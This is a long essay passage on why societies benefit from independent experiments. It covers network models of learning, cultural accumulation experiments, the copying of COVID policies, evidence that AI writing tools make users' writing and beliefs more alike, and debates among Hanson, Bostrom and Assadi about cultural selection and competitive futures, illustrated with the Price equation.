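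Prescribing the old drug produces no new information, because its success rate is already known. If every doctor gives up on the new drug, they get no more evidence about it, so they won't find out if they were wrong to give up.

A little bad luck can lead doctors to abandon a better drug. Suppose a doctor is 52 percent confident that the new drug is better and sees it work for 485 patients out of 1,000. Even if the drug is better, a result at least that bad will turn up about one time in six. Each success multiplies the odds that the new drug is better by 0.501/0.499, and each failure divides them by the same amount. With 30 more failures than successes, the odds shrink by about 11 percent, so the doctor's confidence falls to 49 percent and the doctor goes back to the old drug. If all the doctors see the same unlucky results, many of them may fall below 50 percent together. If they are arranged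 in a ring and each hears only from two neighbours, most will never see those results, and someone is more likely to keep testing the new drug long enough to win the others back.

Zollman compared rings, fully linked networks and other networks of three to ten members, as well as every possible six-member network. More links made the groups faster but less accurate.

Rosenstock and colleagues then ran the simulations over a much wider range of conditions, at least 10,000 times for each setting. With ten doctors and 1,000 patients each, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new drug worked 51 percent of the time, and vanished at 52.5 percent. It also shrank as the group grew. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original success rates, the fully linked network reached the right answer in 99.12 percent of runs and the ring reached it in every run. But the ring took 1,977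 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully linked network. Sparse links helped only when learning was hard, which in this model means few investigators, small batches of data and options nearly equal in quality.

Governing a new technology looks more like the hard case. A government usually has one country to experiment on, few others are similar enough for a fair comparison, and good and bad rules may take years to produce different results. But Rosenstock and colleagues caution that such simple models match real communities only loosely. The delay is also a serious problem if the technology is moving fast. If a round took a year, the ring of 100 would need almost two thousand years.

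They also point out better ways to avoid settling too early than hiding good data. Investigators can demand more evidence before they change their minds, and some can keep testing the less popular option. For governments, that would mean sharing every result but being slow to abandon a policy after a single foreign failure or adopt one after a single foreign success.

### When the best answer combines two others

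Zollman's doctors choose between two finished products. Many inventions instead combine things that people developed separately, and isolation may help their development for a different reason. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016), 144 students in groups of six played a computer game in which they mixed ingredients, three at a time, into a remedy for a virtual virus. Each student had 72 turns. Good mixtures unlocked new ingredients along two separate lines of development, A and B. Remedies improved as a player advanced along either line, but going beyond the third step required an ingredient from each line.

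In half the groups, all six players saw one another's results after every turn. The other groups were split into three pairs, and for the first 36 turns each player saw only their partner's results. After that, players took turns visiting another pair for three turns at a time.

| | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the third step on line A | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
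| Reached the third step on line B | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Reached both | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

The fully connected groups did better at first. Their members quickly copied whoever was ahead, so the whole group pursued only one line of remedies, and by then starting on the other would have lost them points. On average, they stopped finding better remedies after only 35 turns. All seven partly connected groups that reached the third step in both lines went on to combine them.

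Isolation did not always produce variety. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all the pairs happened to choose the same line, so their visitors had nothing new to share.

The result depends on the game, which Derex and Boyd designed to reward combination. In an earlier experiment, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found that better-connected groups did better at a difficult search. Their players looked for the best spot on a map and could jump anywhere at any time, so a group stuck in a poor place could leave. Derex and Boyd also note that copying was effortless in their game. In real life, small isolated groups invent less and can lose skills altogether.

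A middle level of contact may therefore be best. The title of a follow-up study, *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018), refers to this as "intermediate levels of population fragmentation". A review, *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, supports a similar view with simulations and studies of hunter-gatherers. Researchers have recorded 32 medicinal plants used by the BaYaka of the Congo basin, but no individual knows them all. The knowledge is spread across camps that exchange visitors from time to time. In the simulations of *Cultural selection shapes network structure*, people in better-connected groups became more skilled at fewer things, with a sudden shift once each person had about five contacts.

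None of this gives a figure for how much trade, travel or news should pass between countries, but the right amount depends on the kind of problem they face. If AI policy means finding which of a few known rules works best, quick and full exchange is probably right. If the best system will combine, say, one country's approach to liability with another's approach to testing, it would help for each country to develop its approach for some years before everyone adopts the current favourite.

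### Copying without learning

In the spring of 2020, governments quickly copied each other's COVID-19 restrictions without waiting for results. *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost 80 percent of OECD countries adopted the same four restrictions within two weeks in March. They did so even though these countries, most of them rich democracies, differed in their hospitals, their populations and how far the virus had spread.

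A common emergency could produce that pattern without any copying. Sebhatu and colleagues therefore tested whether a government acted sooner when more countries in its region had already done so, controlling for the state of the epidemic, the health system and the population. They found that other countries' decisions had a strong influence. Stronger democracies were slower to act but more sensitive to what their neighbours did. The researchers suggest that when nobody knows what works, leaders who follow other countries are less open to the accusation that they did too little.

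Some of this imitation may have been sensible. A neighbour's decision gives information about a virus that is about to cross the border, and when infections double every few days, more people die while governments wait for proof. But governments cannot have been copying policies they had seen succeed, because a school closure takes weeks to affect the number of deaths, and most of these governments acted before any such evidence could have come in from Europe. A widely read simulation from Imperial College London, published in the middle of that fortnight, suggested that banning public events would have relatively little effect, but the bans still spread.

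Copying of this kind moves the world from the top row of the table towards the bottom one and leaves less to learn from afterwards. Sweden kept its schools open for children under sixteen, and researchers have relied on it heavily as a comparison ever since. The lesson is still disputed. Sweden had far more deaths than its Nordic neighbours in 2020, but its excess mortality over three years was, by most estimates, among the lowest in Europe.

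### Trials of values

*What We Owe the Future* extends the case for experiments from policies to values. In passages that Hanson quotes on Overcoming Bias, MacAskill argues that many moral changes could easily have gone another way, so today's common values may not be the best ones. The book also argues that growing faster or having more children doesn't make a society morally better. MacAskill would rather have values spread because people find them convincing, through reasoning, empathy and free speech, than because the societies that hold them outgrow the rest. Political experiments preserve alternatives while people debate which values are best.

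*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse, adds that people today have almost no idea what the best possible future would look like, so committing to one vision of it would be a great mistake. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the search for that future to a voyage to an unknown island, which is more likely to succeed if the ship can send out several small boats and if not everyone has to land.

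It is hard to tell whether a trial of a different way of life has succeeded. People can compare drugs by how many patients recover, but they judge a way of life by the values they already hold. A trial can still settle some of their disagreements, because moral arguments often contain predictions. When New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, opponents in other countries were warning that it would ruin family life. New Zealand's families carried on much as before, which made the warning harder to believe. But this evidence did not persuade people who thought that politics was not a woman's place. Swiss men had decades of evidence from Germany, Austria, Italy and France, but did not give women the vote in national elections until 1971.

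Hanson has a different reason to doubt that this kind of learning will achieve much. He does not think careful deliberation has done much to change values so far.

Eric Schliesser, a philosopher who reviewed MacAskill's book on Crooked Timber, objects to the attitude behind the proposal. He argues that preserving a "plurality of values" so that humanity can go on exploring differs from accepting people who firmly disagree, some of whom are closed-minded or want no moral risks taken. Schliesser draws on the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who argued that people need protection from being forced into ends they find repugnant more than they need the freedom to choose their own. Many believers do not regard their religion as an experiment and would be insulted to hear that its purpose was to supply evidence for others. Schliesser expects indignation and political resistance, especially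 because nobody has authorised longtermists to plan on humanity's behalf.

MacAskill's own argument provides a partial answer to this objection. Communities that refuse to change are useful to everyone else, much as the stubborn investigators in Rosenstock's discussion are useful to other investigators. For example, anyone who wonders what life without cars is like can observe the Amish, even though the Amish don't live that way to inform others. People in a morally exploratory world therefore have reason to tolerate those who do not want to explore.

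But that reason applies only while people are still searching for the right values. If most people became convinced that they had found them, the remaining dissenters would have no more evidence to offer, and an argument from discovery would no longer justify protecting them. Kukathas's argument still would, because it does not depend on anyone learning anything. People who want diversity to last also need a principle of that kind.

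### Whether AI makes the trials less independent

If people everywhere draft their essays, laws and sermons with the help of a few similar AI systems, their choices may become more alike even if no government requires it. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports a small test of this with 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country. Each wrote four short pieces in English: one about a favourite food, one about a public figure, one about a festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some received suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o as they typed.

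The average similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic rose from 0.48 without AI suggestions to 0.54 with them, on a scale where 1 means identical. A simple classifier identified the writer's country correctly 90.6 percent of the time without suggestions and 83.5 percent with them. For the emails, which contained no festivals or dishes that could reveal the writer's country, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from random guessing. The suggestions moved Indian writing towards ordinary American writing more than they moved American writing towards Indian writing.

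The system always suggested Christmas first. Indians who wrote about Diwali anyway tended, with AI, to describe sweets, presents and family warmth, and to leave out the worship. But Indians chose Christmas only slightly more often with AI (five of 36) than without it (three of 24), a difference too small to prove much. The experiment was also a single paid session, so it shows what people write while AI is prompting them, but not whether their tastes or beliefs change.

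Using different AI models may offset this effect less than one might hope, because their suggestions are often similar. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description, with 50 answers to each. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity between one model's own answers to a request was above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When the team asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most of the answers described time as a river.

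A re-analysis published in September 2026 makes these figures less alarming. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that any two answers to the same question will resemble each other somewhat. They found that pairs of answers expressing different ideas had a typical similarity of about 0.7, with 20 to 32 percent of pairs above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Nobody had measured how similar human answers would be, and people were comparing time to a river long before language models existed.

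Schaeffer and colleagues do not dispute the concentration. In their test of 15 newer models, 80.5 percent of the answers compared time to a river. The rest compared it to many other things, including a pickpocket and a glacier, and changing the prompt reliably produced more variety. So people who want unusual ideas from an AI system can get them. But Jiang and colleagues reasonably argue that users should not have to do this work, since most will accept the first answer.

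### When people and machines learn from each other

A more worrying possibility is that AI systems learn people's opinions and then repeat them back as if they were independent evidence. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this loop mathematically. In the model, a group of people try to estimate a quantity, and each makes new, imperfect measurements in every round. They do not talk to each other, but they all consult one AI system, which bases its opinion entirely on theirs. The system gives each person's opinion a weight λ₁, and each person gives the system's opinion a weight λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other's stated confidence completely.

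The mistake in the model is double counting: a person tells the AI what they think, hears it back mixed with everyone else's views, and takes it as fresh support. With *N* − 1 people, each trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies their confidence by (*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂. If this product is below 1, the echo fades and the measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates only at a steady rate. Chance errors in the early measurements then determine what everyone believes, and people become ever more certain of something false. With 100 people, this happens even when the weights λ₁ and λ₂ are just above 0.1.

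The model leaves out much that would help, such as people talking to each other and checking facts, and AI systems learning from sources other than their users' opinions. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so a system with a billion users does not automatically cross the threshold.

The team looked for signs of the loop in about 838,000 conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models on a public website over a year. They measured the variety of concepts in what users wrote, focusing on morality, politics and religion. The trend in variety turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Over the longer term, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the team tracked the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety,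 but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and do not know why the drops occurred. A new version may have encouraged people to use the site for different things.

These studies concern metaphors, short essays and chat messages. None tested whether governments that consult the same AI systems end up with the same laws. AI could also improve the other steps that the argument for experiments relies on, since a small country's officials can now read translated evidence from anywhere in the world in an afternoon. The danger is that everyone reads the evidence with the same assistant and draws the same conclusion.

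### Nationally built models

One remedy is for countries to build their own systems, and several have. Switzerland's universities trained a model called Apertus from scratch, using a large share of text in languages other than English. Singapore's SEA-LION is meant for the languages of Southeast Asia. Some versions are adapted from Google's Gemma or from Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, so a national model may still be built on a foreign one.

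Even separate development may not bring much variety. Jiang and colleagues found that answers from the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had an average similarity of 0.82 with those from a Qwen model, also Chinese, and 0.81 with those from the American GPT-4o. The team suggests that developers in different regions may use the same data or train on text from other companies' models, but could not tell which. The requests were all in English, so the same models might differ more in Chinese. They do differ on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, because Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Other societies can learn little about what works from differences that reflect what a government will allow.

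Even a model that reflected its country well could make people there more alike. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, AI suggestions made Indians write more like other Indians, and Americans more like other Americans. A single Indian model might keep American habits out of Indian writing while reducing the differences between writing in Kerala and Punjab.

The model from Qiu and colleagues nonetheless suggests a good reason to have several AI systems. When a population's beliefs diverge from the evidence, where they end up depends on chance. Populations with separate systems would usually settle on different errors, and each could notice that the others disagreed. A single system for everybody would remove that disagreement. Separate systems would help only if people still took foreign evidence seriously, which is hard for a population that has become certain it is right.

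## How selection between cultures corrects errors and erodes values

A society that ignores foreign evidence can still lose ground to its neighbours. When societies with different customs grow at different rates, the customs of the faster-growing ones become more common, even if nobody changes their mind. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade marriage and sex, had several thousand members in the United States in the 1840s because they won converts and took in orphans. Later the converts stopped coming, and today only a handful remain, in one village in Maine.

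Biologists call this process selection. It can work on customs because people learn them from earlier generations and alter them a little. Lewens (2024), in *Cultural Selection*, describes the pattern as "descent with modification" and compares it with Darwinian evolution.

Writers on the long-run future draw opposite conclusions from selection between cultures. Robin Hanson thinks humanity relies on it to get rid of harmful customs, and that it has become too weak to do so. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, and Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, fear that unchecked selection could remove much of what makes life worth living.

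### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price, an American chemist who had taught himself genetics, published an equation that separates two ways in which an average can change. Applied to societies, it reads:

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) / w̄ + E(*w* × Δ*z*) / w̄

Here *z* is the amount of some trait in each society, such as days of rest per week, and z̄ is its average over everyone in the world. A society's growth factor, *w*, is its population in the next generation divided by its population now, and w̄ is the average growth factor. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if societies with more of the trait grow faster, negative if they grow more slowly, and zero if the trait and growth do not vary together. Δ*z* is the change in the trait within a society from one generation to the next, and E is the average across societies, weighted by population.

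The change in the average is the sum of a selection term, which comes from some societies growing more than others, and a transmission term, which comes from changes inside each society.

Two imaginary societies, Highland and Lowland, start with 100 people each. Highlanders rest three days a week and Lowlanders only one. Highland produces less food and shrinks to 90 people in the next generation, while Lowland grows to 150.

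| | Highland | Lowland | World average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now | 100 | 100 | |
| Days of rest now | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| People in the next generation | 90 | 150 | |
| Days of rest if children copy their parents | 3 | 1 | 1.75 |
| Days of rest if children add half a day | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |

The growth factors are 0.9 and 1.5, with an average of 1.2. Highland is 0.3 below average in growth and one day above average in rest, while Lowland is 0.3 above and one day below. The product of these differences is −0.3 for each society, so the covariance is −0.3, and dividing by 1.2 gives a selection term of −0.25 days. If children in both societies rest half a day more than their parents did, the transmission term is +0.5 days. Average rest then rises by a quarter of a day, even though the society that rests less grows faster.

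Suppose that too much rest eventually ruins a society. Then the example shows what Hanson fears, because selection was pushing against rest but the change inside both societies was twice as strong. Now suppose that rest is one of the best things in life. Selection will remove it as soon as change inside the societies stops making up the loss, which is what Bostrom fears.

The selection term depends on differences in both custom and growth rate. The covariance would be zero if both societies rested two days a week, or if they kept their separate customs but grew at the same rate. Halving both gaps cuts the selection term to a quarter.

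The equation is only bookkeeping and holds for any change, whatever its cause. Its transmission term covers everything that happens inside societies, from aimless fashion to careful learning from a neighbour's results.

### Hanson's case that selection has become too weak

Hanson's argument starts from the idea, popularised by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich in *The Secret of Our Success*, that humans have succeeded as a species more by copying each other than by individual cleverness. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay that followed an interview with Hanson, quotes him as saying that this process needs enough variety in behaviour, and enough selection among the variants, to keep up with changes in the environment and with a culture's own drift. Hanson uses *cultural drift* to mean change in norms that is not steered by whether they help a society survive and grow.

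Hanson worries about customs that are hard for one person or firm to change alone because they depend on what everybody else does, such as the age at which people marry, how long they study and what earns them respect. A couple who want five children, for example, will have a hard time in a city built for families of one or two. A company can try a new way of paying its staff on its own, and it loses money if the idea is bad. But whole cultures have to try out different shared customs, and Hanson thinks that only competition between cultures reliably removes the bad ones. He compares these customs to the features that define a species, which in his view evolve faster when there are many small species. On The Jim Rutt Show's *EP 235 Robin Hanson on Beware Cultural Drift* (2024), he also compared the cultures of companies, which are numerous and often fail, with those of whole societies, which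 are few and rarely fail.

According to Hanson, every condition for healthy cultural evolution has worsened. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures merged into a few hundred national ones, and then into a single global elite culture. Cultures now rarely die, thanks to health, wealth and peace. The world economy doubles in less than twenty years, so customs go out of date sooner. Modern societies also treat activists as heroes, and activists change norms for reasons that have little to do with survival. The main remaining selection pressure is the difference in birth rates, which takes centuries to have much effect.

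His main evidence that norms have drifted into harmful forms is falling birth rates, though he thinks rising loneliness, addiction and mental illness may be further signs. He expects the world's population to shrink and innovation to stop in 50 to 100 years. Insular groups with large families, such as the Amish or the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews), would then repopulate the world over several centuries.

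*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* summarizes a 2024 talk in which Hanson said that the Amish and Mennonites double their numbers every twenty years. There are about 400,000 Amish in North America, so at that rate they would reach eight billion in a little under three centuries. That projection assumes they will change very little in that time. In 2004 Bostrom used the Hutterites as an example of a fast-growing sect, citing a 1953 study in which the average woman had nine children. Hutterite families have become much smaller since that study.

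### Whether the world's cultures have merged

In 2024 Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev tested whether values around the world are becoming more alike. They used the World Values Survey, which has questioned representative samples in seven rounds since 1981. They kept the 40 questions about values that appeared in every round and the 76 countries that took part at least twice, leaving answers from 406,185 people. For each question, they calculated every country's average answer and measured how far apart the averages were.

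The averages moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. Their spread grew by 141 percent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61 percent on euthanasia and by 42 percent on whether obedience is an important quality in children. Between the survey's first and latest rounds in each country, the share of people choosing obedience fell from 39 to 18 percent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 percent in Pakistan.

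Rising incomes did not bring the same values everywhere. Income per head roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to about $50,000. Acceptance of homosexuality rose in both places, but more in Canada, so the gap between them widened by half. Countries close to each other became more alike, so the pattern looks more like several regional blocs than one world culture.

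In *World Value Drift*, Hanson called these results "mildly good news", but objected that the differences have little to do with birth rates and that variety is still far too low. He also thinks that the world's elites are probably much closer to the rich Western trend than their compatriots are, and that other people tend to follow elites eventually.

The survey samples whole populations, so it cannot settle the point about elites. But if other people followed elites quickly, national averages should have moved closer together over forty years, and they moved apart. The timing gives Hanson's view some support, because on the most divisive questions most of the widening came in the first five rounds, which ended in 2009, and the gap has changed little since. An eighth round of the World Values Survey, planned for 2024 to 2026, could show whether the gap has begun to close.

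The divergence is also less useful to selection than its size suggests. Much of it arose because rich Western countries moved far in one direction while average answers in Asia and Africa barely changed. This resembles one large experiment with a comparison group more than dozens of separate experiments. Hanson can also argue that the West's movement is itself drift, since no rival forced Western countries to change their views on divorce or euthanasia.

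### What falling birth rates show

Humanity has probably fallen below replacement fertility, the birth rate at which each generation replaces itself. According to an analysis quoted in IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026), this has never happened before, even during wars or pandemics.

The decline in birth rates is concentrated in low- and middle-income countries, according to Fernández-Villaverde (2026) in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*. Iran and Thailand, for example, are both below replacement. If Western individualism were the cause, birth rates should have held up where people reject it. Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick attribute the decline to modernity, which makes it easy to have no children and more expensive to have a third.

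Hanson could answer that the harmful norms are ones the values survey hardly covers, such as long schooling, late marriage and very intensive parenting, which have spread to Tehran and Seoul as well as Stockholm. Costs and norms are also hard to separate, because a third child costs more where every child is expected to have private tutors. Still, if costs are the main cause, governments could raise fertility by changing prices without changing what people value. South Korea has spent well over $200 billion trying to do this since 2006, but its fertility rate still fell to 0.72 children per woman in 2023. That is some evidence for Hanson, although the spending may have been badly designed or too small relative to the true cost of a child.

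Birth rates are also an incomplete measure of a culture's success, because cultures can recruit. Catholic monasteries have lasted some fifteen centuries although monks are not supposed to have children. The Shakers, who were also celibate, did well for decades by recruiting. In the Price equation, *w* should therefore count converts and immigrants as well as births, and subtract people who leave. A culture with few births could maintain its numbers for a long time by attracting people from other cultures, as many rich countries do through immigration, but not indefinitely if the countries those migrants come from also had too few births to replace their populations.

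The step from fewer people to no innovation is weaker. It relies on economic models in which people are the source of new ideas, including one by Charles Jones, who wrote that his results "are not a forecast". Robert Boyd, a leading researcher on cultural evolution, thinks that universities and other specialised institutions have made progress depend less on the number of people. Hanson replies that Boyd probably does not know the relevant economics.

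Hanson accepted that cheap human-level AI would let innovation continue, but doubted it would arrive in time. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* found this "quite pessimistic given recent progress". But AI would not stop norms from drifting, and it might further reduce variety by making people's choices more alike.

### How fast selection between groups can work

Selection between groups was slow even when groups died out often. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson collected anthropologists' records from New Guinea, where about 2 to 31 percent of local groups died out or broke up each generation. They estimated that at those rates, a custom that helped the group would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread.

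An economy that doubles every twenty years doubles 25 times in five centuries. The small peasant cultures that Hanson describes could not have adapted their deepest customs to industrial life through selection between groups alone. Restoring as much variety as they had would not be enough either, even if anyone knew how to do it.

Faster correction has to come through the transmission term, when people notice that a custom does harm and drop it. Foot-binding in China shows that people can abandon a custom even when nobody can safely do so alone. Families bound their daughters' feet because men would not marry women with unbound feet. Around 1900, reformers founded associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and to let their sons marry women with unbound feet. In one rural county south of Beijing, nearly all girls had bound feet in 1889 and almost none did thirty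 years later.

Activists, whom Hanson blames for drift, ended foot-binding. But many of them argued that the custom made China look weak and ridiculous to foreign powers, so rivalry and comparison with other societies also influenced the change. Activism sometimes goes right, and probably does so more often when activists can see how other societies live.

### The opposite worry

Hanson regards low birth rates as a malfunction, but they look better to someone who fears selection, because they have left people with wealth and leisure for things that do not increase their numbers. Bostrom points out that average income rises only if the economy grows faster than the population. The economy has done so for the last two centuries, partly because people have had fewer children than they could support. Evolution gave people a desire for sex and a love of children, but no great desire to have as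 many descendants as possible, and birth control now lets them have sex without having children. Bostrom calls this an "evolutionary disequilibrium".

Selection might end this interval by favouring people who want large families, or technology might end it much faster. Bostrom's scenarios involve *uploads*, which are computer copies of human minds. An upload could copy itself almost instantly, so a population of uploads could double in days and use up any surplus.

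In one scenario, competing uploads buy more and more of their mental functions from specialists, starting with arithmetic and ending with decisions about their own lives. Cheaper rivals replace those who prefer to do their own thinking. The result may be a rich and complicated economy with nobody conscious in it. In a second scenario, the workers remain conscious, but the most successful do only dull, repetitive work. Humour, love, art and play die out because they no longer help anyone compete.

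One objection is that play and art may always be useful as displays. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy enough to grow and carry it, and people show off their wit, strength and wealth. Bostrom replies that advanced beings could use methods that take fewer resources, just as a bank checks a customer's accounts rather than their watch. Some displays are also worthless in themselves, such as the potlatch ceremonies in which chiefs of the American Northwest competed by destroying their own property. Bostrom does not predict either scenario. He uses them to weaken the belief that evolution can be trusted to continue in a good direction because it has done so in the past.

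A way of life can lose this competition without dying out. Suppose Highland grows by 10 percent per generation instead of shrinking, while Lowland still grows by 50 percent. After ten generations, Highland has grown from 100 people to 259, but Lowland has 5,767, and Highland's share of the world's population has fallen from half to about 4 percent. Bostrom would count this as a disaster too if Lowland's way of life were worthless, because Lowland would take up land and energy that could have supported something better.

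### Farming as an unchosen future

Assadi defines an *evolutionary future* as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Competition that a society sets up on purpose, such as markets or elections, does not by itself meet this definition, because its results are part of what the society chose. An evolutionary future can be good or bad.

The main historical example is the change from hunting and gathering to farming. Farming produced more food from the same land, so farmers had larger populations and tended to win fights with foragers over territory. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Yet skeletons show that early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease than foragers. Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi objects that farming was not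 a mistake, because nobody had chosen it for humanity.

Assadi presents this account of farming as plausible but not certain. Ancient DNA has since supported it for Europe, where the first farmers descended mostly from Anatolian migrants. It is harder to say whether the outcome was bad, because the early farmers' lives were worse but their descendants invented writing and vaccines.

Modern people may underrate competition because so much around them seems to be a matter of choice. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels and have survived, though Assadi thinks this puts them at an economic disadvantage. But today's wealth may be temporary, since a fixed stock of resources may support only so much income and population could eventually catch up. Technology also changes so fast that selection has little time to favour the customs best suited to any one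 stage. If progress slowed, selection would have that time.

### Three ways to prevent it

Assadi describes three conditions, any of which could in principle let people escape competitive pressure. One is a world government, which could forbid practices that people dislike but that give an advantage to whoever adopts them. It might grow out of existing international bodies or come about by conquest. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 percent of the world's output to about 15 percent, and a similar burst of growth might take a country from 15 percent to 95. But even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a small part of the time that the Earth can support life. A world government might also become a permanent tyranny, so Assadi urges great caution about trying to create one.

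Under *strong multilateral coordination*, independent powers would agree to hold back and enforce the agreement themselves. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered places, drew lots for them and moved along by one place each day. They policed the system without outside help. States find such agreements harder because they hide their strength from each other and cannot reliably commit to keeping their promises. They could deposit money that they would lose if they cheated, or jointly build machines to enforce a treaty, but a state could secretly rig such a machine. In a 2015 contest, programmers had to write software for checking nuclear warheads whose code looked correct but hid a way to cheat. The winning entry could accept an object containing very little nuclear material as a genuine warhead.

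*Strong defensive advantage* would let a society ignore its competitors because they could not overrun it. The people of the Andaman Islands kept their way of life for thousands of years after farming spread across the nearby mainland, partly because farmers could not easily reach them. In the very distant future, the expansion of the universe will carry groups of galaxies out of each other's reach, which would protect any inhabitants from those in other groups.

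Bostrom recognises only one remedy, a singleton. A country that protected leisure at home would still compete with countries that did not, so selection "would simply reemerge at a higher level". Governments that foresaw this might even abandon their protections early. Bostrom differs from Assadi less than it seems, because he counts a stable alliance, or even a shared moral code that enforces itself, as a singleton. Assadi's main addition is strong defence, which would let Highland keep its three days of rest however large Lowland became, but would not stop Lowland from settling all the empty land.

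### A lower bound on the risk

If an evolutionary future is certain when none of the three conditions holds, its probability must be at least the probability that all three are absent:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi does not argue for particular numbers. Those in the table are invented to illustrate the method.

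| View of the future | No world government | No strong coordination | No strong defensive advantage | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain about everything | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 21% |
| Moderately hopeful about each | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 6.4% |
| Almost sure that states will coordinate | 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.7% |

To get the bound below 1 percent, a person must be almost sure of one condition or nearly 80 percent sure of each. The probabilities also have to be conditional. A world might fail to form a government because its powers distrust each other, and that distrust would also make coordination less likely.

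The figures assume that humanity avoids extinction and that AI systems do not seize power. If there were a 20 percent chance of extinction or AI takeover, the 21 percent in the top row would fall to about 17 percent. The true risk could be higher than the bound, because even if a world government existed, it might fail to control competition.

The weak point of this estimate is its assumption that the absence of all three conditions always leads to an evolutionary future. Competition might be too mild to matter, or might favour what people want. If their absence led to an evolutionary future only half the time, the figure in the top row would be about 10 percent instead of 21. Even so, dismissing the possibility requires a reason for confidence, and history provides little, because most of it took place without any of the three conditions.

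### Whether what survives deserves to

Hanson and Bostrom could agree on every number in the Price equation and still disagree about whether selection should be stronger or weaker. Bostrom observes that a plague that killed every mammal would have proved fitter than mammals, but its victory would not be good. *Cultural Evolution and its Discontents* makes the same point about ideologies, which it compares to parasites. Those that survive are good at protecting and reproducing themselves, but may not benefit the people who hold them.

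Hanson gives survival more weight. He judges societies partly by how adaptive they are in the biological sense, and one recent post is titled *Prefer Evolved To Folk Morality* (Hanson, 2026). *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks what has gone wrong if the Amish replace a culture that does not reproduce, since selection is then working as it should. Hanson replied that people value things about their present culture that the replacement would destroy, and that Romans who liked their culture should have wanted to prevent its fall. That judgement is made from inside a culture and does not follow from selection. Hanson even expects that people in a poorer future would discard truth-seeking, which he holds sacred.

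His stronger point is that a culture has to last for its values to have a future. But lasting requires much less than growing as fast as possible. A society without dangerous rivals only needs to replace its members, and can spend the rest of its effort on whatever it likes. A society in fierce competition has to keep up with its most single-minded rival. Hanson worries that modern societies are failing even to replace their members, while Bostrom and Assadi fear a world in which everyone has to keep up with such rivals. Both could be right, since falling birth rates are a problem of this century and the multiplication of digital minds might come later.

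Both camps want to intervene in selection. Hanson invented *futarchy*, a form of government in which people agree on a measure of success and betting markets predict which policies will achieve it. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he hopes that governments could use it to reverse cultural drift, but admits that they might use their competence to avoid competition and drift faster. He warned in October 2026 that without ways to adapt "besides mass death and fragmentation", civilisations may keep rising and falling indefinitely. Bostrom would want a singleton to tax the ways of life that threaten to crowd out everything else and subsidise the ones worth keeping.

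Simon Goldstein, commenting on MacAskill's essay about viatopia, suggested a way to combine these aims. The world would keep many types of civilisation, let new ones arise, and arrange the competition so that the societies whose people fare best also grow fastest. In the Price equation, the covariance between growth and welfare would then be positive. Suppose that rest is a good measure of welfare, and that a common fund moves enough food to Highland to change the growth factors to 1.3 for Highland and 1.1 for Lowland. The selection term changes from −0.25 to +0.08 days per generation, so selection now increases rest, though declines in rest within the two societies could still cancel the gain.

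Someone would have to run the fund and make Lowland pay into it, which requires either a common authority or the kind of coordination that Assadi describes. Someone would also have to measure welfare, and societies would learn to score well on the measure. If the fund rewarded days of rest, for example, many societies might declare them without actually resting. *The sterile society* (Tan, 2026) argues that competition generally rewards pursuing such stand-ins for the real goal, and that it removes the variety that later adaptation depends on.

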